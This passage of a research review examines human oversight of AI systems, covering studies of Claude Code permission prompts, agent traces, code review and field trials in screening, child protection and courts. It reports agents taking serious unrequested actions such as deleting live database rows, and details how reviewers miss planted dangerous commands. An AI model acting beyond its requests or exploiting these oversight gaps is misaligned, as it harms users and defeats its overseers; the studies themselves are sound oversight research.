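People could hardly tell good plans from bad ones. In the groups that could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% of people trusted each flawed plan, and 81% to 97% trusted each correct one. At least 80% trusted the currency plan, which never worked. Current models plan far better than GPT-3.5, so the success rates are a poor guide to today's agents. The result on trust may hold for longer, since a better model's flawed plans should look at least as plausible.

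### Approving each step

Step approval gives a person the chance to stop every dangerous action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how often people use that chance. The company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code, its coding agent, in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which had no real effect if approved.

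Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the check let through, so using them as a second safeguard after the check would have added very little.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue and is the most direct experimental evidence for it so far. But fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts. Turan modeled a tiring reviewer who catches everything at first. If real reviewers start at 17%, showing them fewer harmless requests can at best keep them at that level.

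The decline may also have another cause. Each tester faced only one planted command, so the two rates compare different people rather than the same people as they tired. The testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start.

Other features of the study could have raised or lowered the catch rate. The testers had no stake in the project and nothing of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than a developer working on her company's code. But they also knew that somebody was assessing them, which may have made them more careful. Each session had only one planted command, so the study can't show whether catching one would have made a tester more alert afterwards. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the result to explain why it was making the automated check the default.

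The company doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. As in the off-switch example, the catch rate alone isn't enough to judge whether asking them was worthwhile.

Part of the difficulty may be that permission prompts typically show a command and not its effect on the user's files, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. That can't be the whole explanation here, since the planted commands were openly dangerous. People may also read single commands less carefully than plans. In real use of Claude Code, they reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests.

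In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Every prompt described the action in plain words instead of technical language. Of the 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

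One group had to approve every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest, including all seven that overreached, to the participants. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching actions approved when the person was asked |
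|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 60% | 40% |
| Model screens actions first | 10 | 54% | 46% |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 standing rules, which put off the decision until a prompt appeared in the middle of a task. The rules were supposed to let them decide once, calmly, instead of many times during the task. In this group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, and people had approved 133 of them when asked. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two unwanted actions and no necessary ones, but only ten of the 35 people chose it. People could not have known the rule's effect in advance, so keeping the choice open was not unreasonable.

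Fewer prompts did not make people stricter either. People who had a model screen actions for them answered 10 prompts instead of 18 but approved slightly more of the overreaching actions. This is only weak evidence against approval fatigue, because a session of about 11 minutes may be too short to tire anyone.

The 67% figure is harder to interpret than the other two. People who had chosen "never" for a category didn't get prompts about it, so the prompts went more often to people who were open to such actions. Yan also added people to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, though the original random sample showed a similar difference in blocking. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only design that standing rules did reliably worse than was approving every action. Actions beyond the task can also be welcome. In the group asked to approve every action, 88%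 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would be glad of.

Even so, people in that group blocked 60% of the overreaching actions, far more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped. The actions were very different, so the gap has no single explanation. Plain descriptions probably helped, and the frequency of the problem may have helped too. More than a third of the actions in Yan's simulated day overreached, while the testers met one dangerous command in a whole session. Supervising a real agent that rarely fails is closer to the testers' situation.

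Participants reported high control under all three arrangements, with no reliable difference between them. As with the students who wrote moderation instructions, how much control people felt they had was a poor indicator of how much they actually had.

### Watching the agent work

The moderator might instead let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this kind of monitoring on manipulative web pages. A dark pattern is a design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing their data. Twenty-two people each did eight online tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, doing another eight. Every website contained one dark pattern. While watching, people could pause the recording, approve by letting it continue,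 or disagree by skipping the task.

Tang and colleagues report that supervision made people less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks. Their figures show a higher avoidance rate in ten tasks, a tie at 100% in four and a lower rate in two. Some of the gains were large:

| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default setting | 33% | 80% |
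| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Each percentage is based on roughly a dozen people or fewer, so the result in the last row could easily be due to chance. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from supervision. The comparison was with people working alone, and the researchers had chosen Operator because it avoided more dark patterns than the five other agents they had tested. Operator also stopped at some sensitive points to ask for confirmation, and participants nearly always examined the action when it did.

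The people watching the agent often avoided the trick because they were cautious, not because they noticed it. They tended to end a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. In the abandoned-accounts example, a moderator with this habit would save some members' accounts but also interrupt a lot of harmless work.

While supervising, participants narrowed their attention to what the agent was doing. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the supervised tasks, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags, then went back to the website and saw that they might be too small. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the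 page, often missing an action as they did. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

Better vigilance would not solve this difficulty. A moderator who follows every deletion closely can confirm that each deleted account was silent for a year, but she won't learn from this that the agent has overlooked an entire section of the forum. The experiment also provides little evidence about correction, because participants watching a recording could reject what the agent did but couldn't take over and do it properly.

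### Checking the finished work

Most agents produce a trace, a record of their steps that may include explanations and screenshots. In principle, a person can use it to reconstruct what she didn't watch. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that browses the web and runs code.

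In the first study, people set the agent several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases the agent had failed to find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. In another task, one participant read in the agent's log that three items were in a shopping basket and believed it, although the browser showed two.

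The participants found the full trace long and repetitive, so the second study tried three kinds of summary. People spotted 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written account linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The summaries accompanied different questions, so the comparison is loose. People's explanations for their mistakes are more informative. They often said they accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that an agent visited the right pages in a sensible order without showing that it misread one.

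For the third study, the researchers combined the best features in a new display. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the assumptions, and linked every entry to the relevant step and screenshot. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with it and 73% with the ordinary trace. The published figures imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The difference came from two correct answers that people rejected when using the ordinary trace.

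With the new display, people who correctly identified an error took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the earlier one. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the earlier display. The marks may have contributed to this higher confidence because they followed the agent's own account, so the reviewer saw a green tick if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met.

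Programmers can run an agent's code to get evidence that does not depend on the agent's account. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined how well programmers use this evidence. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In another two, its code passed the supplied tests but had a silent defect. In the last two, the code failed the tests and a comment identified the problem. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, try their own examples and question the agent.

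They readily recognised the visible failures, but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Few had simply accepted the code after the compulsory tests, as a count of how far they got with the silent defects makes clear:

| How far people got | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some further check | 65 |
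| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it by this route | 26 |

They fixed two more without a targeted check. The largest drop was from checking at all to checking something relevant. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal this, and neither did a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund did, because the total should have been zero. To think of that test, a person had to work out where the code might fail. Delegating the job lets people skip this kind of thinking, and asking the agent to "check" its own code did not substitute for it.

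Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though the longer time includes the repair itself. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the rates depend heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

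After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had really worked. Their success with silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to make an extra check, but they recognised more of the defects. Practice may account for part of the improvement. Their confidence barely changed and remained high when they were wrong.

A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only weak evidence that a single success can make people complacent again.

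## Trials in hospitals and public agencies

In a randomised field trial, researchers randomly assign patients or families to a process that includes an AI system or to the usual one. Professionals handle real cases alongside the rest of their work, and researchers track what happens to the patients or families. If one group does better by more than chance would explain, the new process is the likely cause. But unlike in a laboratory experiment, nobody knows in advance which of the system's outputs are wrong, so a trial can show that outcomes improved without showing whether people caught the system's mistakes.

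### The Swedish mammography trial

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The second reading finds some cancers that the first missed, but it doubles the work, and many countries are short of radiologists. A trial in southwest Sweden tested whether an AI system called Transpara could identify the scans that most needed a second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readings.

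In the trial reported in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), the AI system Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. Transpara also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more, but radiologists first read these scans without the marks. Scans in roughly the top 1% carried an "extra high risk" flag, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

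*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added data on cancers diagnosed between screenings.

| Result | AI-supported screening (53,043 women) | Two radiologists (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
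| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with only seven more false alarms. Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved, but assuming 50 scans an hour, they estimated that screening the first 80,000 women took one radiologist 4.6 months less than two readings per scan would have.

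The trial's main measure was the rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings, because these include the ones that radiologists missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The data make an increase of more than 18% unlikely, and the researchers had set 20% in advance as the largest acceptable increase. The trial therefore shows that reducing the number of readings did not lead to many more missed cancers, but it does not show that AI support reduced the number.

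AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings (about 82 versus 93, based on the rates in the table). Unless the groups differed by chance, most of the additional cancers would not have been found before the next screening. Finding them early helps women whose tumours would have grown, but others may be treated for a tumour that would never have harmed them. Reassuringly, 53 of the additional cancers were invasive, and the lowest-grade non-invasive kind did not increase. Later screening rounds should show more clearly how often each happens.

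Lång and colleagues set out to use the AI's influence on radiologists rather than prevent it. They expected high scores to make radiologists look more carefully and low scores to make them less likely to recall healthy women. This was risky because wrong suggestions had misled even experienced mammogram readers in the laboratory. In the trial, however, radiologists often disagreed with the system, recalling only 38.9% of the women whose scans it flagged as "extra high risk".

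Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, 2,875 had scans that scored 10. Radiologists recalled 416 of these women, and half of those recalled had cancer. Recalling all 2,875 would have sent almost 2,500 more women for tests. The radiologists were clearly rejecting false alarms, but these early results came before the follow-up, so they could not show how many of the dismissed scans contained a cancer.

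At the other end of the scale, radiologists found six cancers in 30,464 scans that scored 1 to 7. At 50 scans an hour, that is about one cancer every 100 hours. This work resembles the uneventful monitoring that worried Bainbridge. If a radiologist misses a cancer in one of these scans, it may be a year or more before anyone finds out.

AI support increased detection by 20% among the first 80,000 women and by 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the system and come to trust it more. That trust could also make them check its output less carefully. Lång and colleagues warn that favourable trial results could lead to over-reliance. A 20-month trial can provide little evidence about over-reliance or deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice.

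The trial also can't show how much the radiologists contributed, because it had no group in which the AI worked alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, which compared different ways of reading the same women's scans, including AI alone. One radiologist with AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and AI alone found about 2% fewer, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But even in this study, two radiologists met to discuss the suspicious scans before any woman was recalled.

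### When radiologists chose whether to use AI

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a non-randomized study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read every scan, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI for that scan. The system tagged about 57% of scans as normal. If a radiologist dismissed a scan that the system rated as highly suspicious, an alert called the safety net showed where to look again.

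A simple comparison of the scans read with and without AI would have been misleading because radiologists chose which viewer to use. They could see the "normal" tags in their worklists before choosing. Some read the scans tagged "normal" in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because that software could enlarge all four images at once. The AI group therefore contained more scans that were easy to clear, so the researchers had to replace their planned analysis with one that gave the most weight to scans about equally likely to end up in either group.

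After this adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and the recall rate was slightly lower with AI. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so more than half of the estimated benefit comes from the adjustment. The result held up under several other analyses and is similar to the Swedish one, which makes it more credible. Still, some authors worked for Vara, the company that makes the system, and no adjustment can rule out hidden differences between the groups as reliably as random assignment.

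PRAIM provides more evidence than the Swedish trial about how radiologists and the system corrected each other. Radiologists saw the safety-net alert 2,233 times, always after giving their own judgement. They changed their minds 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although a second radiologist read each scan and might have caught some. Nobody yet knew how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right.

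Radiologists also corrected the system. In the AI group, they recalled 1,905 women whose scans it had tagged as normal, and 20 of these women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% in the main analysis, and recalls would have been 15% lower. By these measures the radiologists added little on such scans, but the 20 women with cancer would have been diagnosed later.

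Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Spending less time on the tagged scans could be sensible or a sign of complacency. To tell which, the researchers would need to know how many cancers radiologists missed in the scans they read quickly.

### Risk scores in child protection

In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet every weekday morning to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. They can investigate only about 30% of the reports. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested whether a risk score would help the teams choose. For 17 months from November 2020, the teams could see the scores only for randomly selected households. The trial covered 4,681 children.

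The score, from 1 to 20, predicted how likely the authorities were to place a child in foster care within two years. The algorithm relied mainly on the family's history with the agency and had no information about the new report, which the team had just read. The social workers' training included examples of why they shouldn't decide on the score alone. For instance, the agency must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child has no history, and a report about a child with a long history may not describe abuse at all.

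Grimon and Mills used hospital records to build an index of harm to the children, combining six kinds of visit that can indicate abuse or neglect, such as visits for injuries. When teams could see the score, the index fell by 0.05 standard deviations. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children.

The teams did not investigate more families overall, or more families with high scores, but they seem to have chosen better which ones to investigate. Investigators found an injury in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it had not. The teams' notes also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers spent less effort piecing together a family's history and more on working out what the new report meant in light of that history. Most of the benefit came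 in complicated cases.

The score also appears to have changed which children the teams investigated. Without it, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk scores than other children with similar scores, but the rates were about the same when teams had the score. The size of this effect is very uncertain because the sample included only 170 Black children.

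The evidence on harm is also weaker than the main result suggests. The effect on the harm index was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and none of the index's six components showed a significant effect on its own. Grimon and Mills had specified the components in advance, but not how they would combine them. They found no clear effect on new reports about the same children or on removals from home. The trial is good evidence that a score can change how people allocate investigations, but weaker evidence of how much this protects children.

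Grimon and Mills also conclude that people using the algorithm did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They could not test this directly because state law requires investigations in some cases regardless of the score, so they estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm, this rule did no better than people using the algorithm, but the difference could be due to chance.

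Their most direct evidence about human judgement comes from children with the highest score whom the teams decided not to investigate. These children later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, compared with about 0.1 when they could. This suggests that the teams usually had good reasons for not acting on a high score, though the statistical evidence is again borderline (p = 0.07).

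### Time savings and disuse

Other trials have found no improvement in decisions. In the ALLIANCE trial, which Kremer and colleagues published on medRxiv in 2026, 82 doctors from seven hospitals diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases. One group used Prof. Valmed, a certified diagnostic system, and the other used ordinary search tools. Yesil Science summarises the results in *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026).

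| Result | Diagnostic system | Ordinary search tools |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first diagnosis before using the tool | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct first diagnosis after using the tool | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The doctors with the diagnostic system worked more than twice as fast but were no more accurate. They rated the quality of its support more highly, even though about two thirds of their first diagnoses were wrong. As in the experiments with classifiers and agents, people's impressions did not reliably reflect the results. The doctors worked on set cases rather than treating patients, so the trial has some of the limits of a laboratory study.

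The SHAKED study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, took place in a working emergency department. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports that it followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units over four weeks. Doctors in one unit could consult a system built on several language models. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, but patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units. Yesil does not describe the patients as randomly assigned, so differences between the units could have hidden an effect on length of stay.

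Use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and each additional hour on shift lowered the odds that a doctor would open it by 28%. At that rate, a doctor who used it for two in three patients at the start of a shift would use it for about one in three after four hours. Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue. Fatigue could explain the decline within a shift, but so could a growing queue of patients. Neither explains why use also fell over the four weeks, unless shifts became harder, and the novelty may have worn off.

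Disuse, like over-reliance, can weaken oversight. If the moderator has to open a log to see what her filter has hidden, she may stop doing so late in a busy evening, just as the doctors stopped opening the system. Patients in the emergency department still had a doctor when nobody used the AI, but the forum's filter would keep hiding messages with nobody checking them.

### Joint performance and human control

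Few studies follow the effects of AI as far as the trials in Sweden and Colorado did. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025. Most measured short-term task performance, such as diagnostic accuracy. Even among 26 studies of treatment decisions, only four judged success by what happened to patients.

Of the 140 studies, 121 reported positive results, but these included benefits such as time saved or user satisfaction. Only 86 compared people working with and without AI. Among the 67 diagnostic studies that did so, only 36 also reported how the AI performed alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomised trials.

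In the successful trials in Sweden and Colorado, the AI ranked cases, and people decided whether to recall a woman or investigate a family. People also had information that the AI lacked. The social workers knew what the new report said, and the Swedish radiologists recalled some women because of symptoms the women had described. More than one person took part in difficult decisions, through second readings and consensus meetings in Sweden and team discussions in Colorado. The trials did not vary these features separately, so they can't show which of them mattered.

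The trials also did not directly test human control, which depends on what people add to the AI, especially when it is wrong. They compared people with AI to people without it, which measures what the AI adds to human work. The dismissed flags in Sweden, the 20 cancers in PRAIM and the high-scoring families in Colorado are partial evidence that people can detect the AI's errors and correct them in individual cases. They are weaker evidence of lasting correction. Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM, but never with data from the study, so the radiologists' corrections did not affect how the models classified later scans.

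A direct test would assign some cases to AI alone and others to AI with a person who could overrule it. Where the law or patient safety prevents this, researchers could keep the AI the same and vary the oversight. In the Swedish procedure, for example, researchers could hide the risk score from half of the radiologists until they had read the scan, then compare how many cancers each half missed in low-scoring scans.

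## Usage records and interviews from deployed systems

In trials, people follow a procedure that researchers designed. Records from deployed systems cover months of ordinary work, when people can change the settings or ignore the system. But because these people chose how to work, comparisons between them are less reliable than those in a trial.

### What Claude Code users approve

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users for permission by default before running commands. Users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of plans, and Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click by reflex. That rate alone isn't enough to show this, because if one request in a thousand were dangerous, a reviewer who judged every request perfectly would still approve 99.9% of them.

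The contrast with plans is stronger evidence, but plans and commands differ in more than the attention users give them. A user may reject a plan because she prefers another design, whereas refusing a routine command only delays her work. The figures therefore fit both careless clicking and sensible judgement of mostly harmless requests. Anthropic could distinguish the two in its experiment with 1,053 testers because it planted commands that everyone should have refused.

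Users also arrange to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command. Another 43% had rules such as "allow anything that runs in Python", which give the agent practically the same freedom, since a Python program can also delete files. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

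So a person who is in the loop by default can leave it with one click. The records don't show how many of these users were careless. Some may have run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage.

Experienced users seem to replace approval with looser monitoring. In Anthropic's figures, as summarised by jc-aiwiki, the use of full automatic approval rose from 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with at least 750. The rate of user interruptions also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users may have learned when to step in, or an agent that doesn't stop for approval may need interrupting more often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's account of the study, cautions that some users may just have been adjusting the product to give the agent the independence they wanted. People who disliked the agent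 also probably stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions, which could skew the comparison.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, where a model rather than the user checks the agent's actions.

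These are percentages of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automatic ones. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones would have involved serious harm, so it would have been slightly more common in auto mode despite that mode's lower percentage. If the systems flagged both modes equally often, serious harm was far less common in auto mode.

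Users also chose their mode, since auto mode was still optional, and those who turned it on may have been more experienced or kept better backups. A developer might use auto mode for a weekend prototype but approve commands by hand when working on her company's live database. Manual approval would then look dangerous because people used it where serious harm was possible. Auto mode could instead look more dangerous if people gave it longer tasks, with more chances for something to go wrong.

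In manual approval mode, a harmful command may run without anyone seeing it, because users' standing rules let commands through without a prompt. Auto mode ignores the broadest of those rules. The comparison is therefore better evidence about how manual approval works in practice than about what a careful reviewer could achieve.

### A faulty score in child protection

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses a software fault as a rare chance to study how professionals responded to wrong outputs in real cases. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, they saw a risk score between 1 and 20 for most reports. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home was high enough, the system marked the report for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's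 approval to drop it. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers sometimes saw miscalculated scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated them.

Hotline workers investigated 66% of all reports that the system marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They responded more strongly to scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The social workers who then visited the families offered services in more than half of the underrated cases and 15% of the others, which suggests that the hotline workers had recognised real need. The hotline workers were less successful with scores that were too high. Outside the top range, they investigated overrated reports about as often as correctly scored ones.

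De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the workers could still hear the allegation and look up the family's correct history, and that they had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. It is not known whether people hired later, who have never worked without a score, would do as well.

The workers may not have noticed that any score was wrong, since judging each report on the call and the records, and giving the score little weight, would produce much the same pattern. They corrected individual cases, but their decisions didn't expose the fault, so the system kept producing wrong scores. The recalculated score is also an imperfect standard because it is only a prediction and may include details that entered the records after the call, though De-Arteaga and colleagues expect those details to matter less than the fault.

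### Judges who override risk scores

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) examines judges' decisions about releasing defendants before trial. The data come from one US city between October 2016 and March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. Judges there saw an algorithm's risk score and recommendation, and could overrule it. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges made less accurate decisions than the algorithm would have, and most chose no better than at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

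Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so these results depend on a statistical method to estimate it. They are also based on a single outcome, misconduct before trial. A judge may knowingly accept more risk by releasing a father whose children have no other carer, and this measure would count the risk but not the children's need for care.

What each group knew helps explain the difference from Allegheny County. The hotline workers could look up facts that the faulty score had left out. The judges were overruling an algorithm that was working as designed, so they needed some insight that it lacked, and most apparently had none. Barring all judges from overriding the algorithm would also prevent the good decisions of the best 10%. A court could try to identify those judges from their records, but with few overrides per judge, it could easily mistake luck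 for skill.

Higher stakes don't necessarily lead people to use algorithmic advice better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but pretrial misconduct barely changed. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30 to 40%. Albright argues that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge, who can share the blame. A person may therefore follow a system's advice without finding it convincing.

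### Colonoscopy without the AI

An overseer may also get worse at the task itself. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off by date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

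| Examinations without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 795 | 648 |
| Median age | 62 | 59 |
| Men | 38% | 45% |
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Advanced adenomas found per 100 patients | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| Patients with cancer found | 6 | 8 |

Adenoma detection fell by six percentage points, a drop unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, who have more adenomas. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

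Whether the doctors lost skill is disputed. The trial randomised whether AI was on, not whether an examination came before or after its introduction, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, reports researcher Venet Osmani's objection that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI. Doctors may have been more tired or rushed. A comment published by Science Media Centre España questions whether someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill within three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

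In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest another interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. If AI reliably spots adenomas, doctors may put less effort into scanning each frame and more into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. That would be harmless as long as hospitals preserved the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong, for instance by scheduling regular work without it.

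The stable rate of advanced adenomas, which are the more dangerous kind, is weak support for this reading. Doctors found so few of them that the data are compatible with a rise or fall of about half.

In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe the study as a source of hypotheses and call for trials to test whether the effect is real. They also point out that part of AI's apparent benefit in earlier randomised trials could be a decline in the comparison group. AI raised adenoma detection in those trials by about eight percentage points compared with doctors working without it, but those doctors may have become worse through using AI on other days.

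A lost habit is as bad as a lost skill for a patient examined on a day when the AI is off, but the remedies differ. A reminder or a few days of unaided work might restore a habit, while a lost skill would need longer retraining. Measuring detection weekly after switching the AI off would help to show which was lost.

### How developers say they oversee agents

Records of clicks don't include people's reasons. Dhanorkar and Passi asked their 17 developers how they kept agents under control, and much of that work happened before the agent started. Developers listed files the agent must never delete and maintained a document of standing instructions. They broke large jobs into pieces small enough to test, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves so that the agent would follow their approach.

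The developers rarely watched the agent while it worked. Some stepped in only when a run took suspiciously long. Correcting an agent halfway through often failed, so one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Developers did most of their checking at the end, when they faced a large amount of unfamiliar code. If they asked for a fix, they had to reread everything because the agent might have changed other parts too.

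The developers used four shortcuts to make this manageable:

- They judged the agent's work by its plan, assuming that it had done what the plan said.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd.
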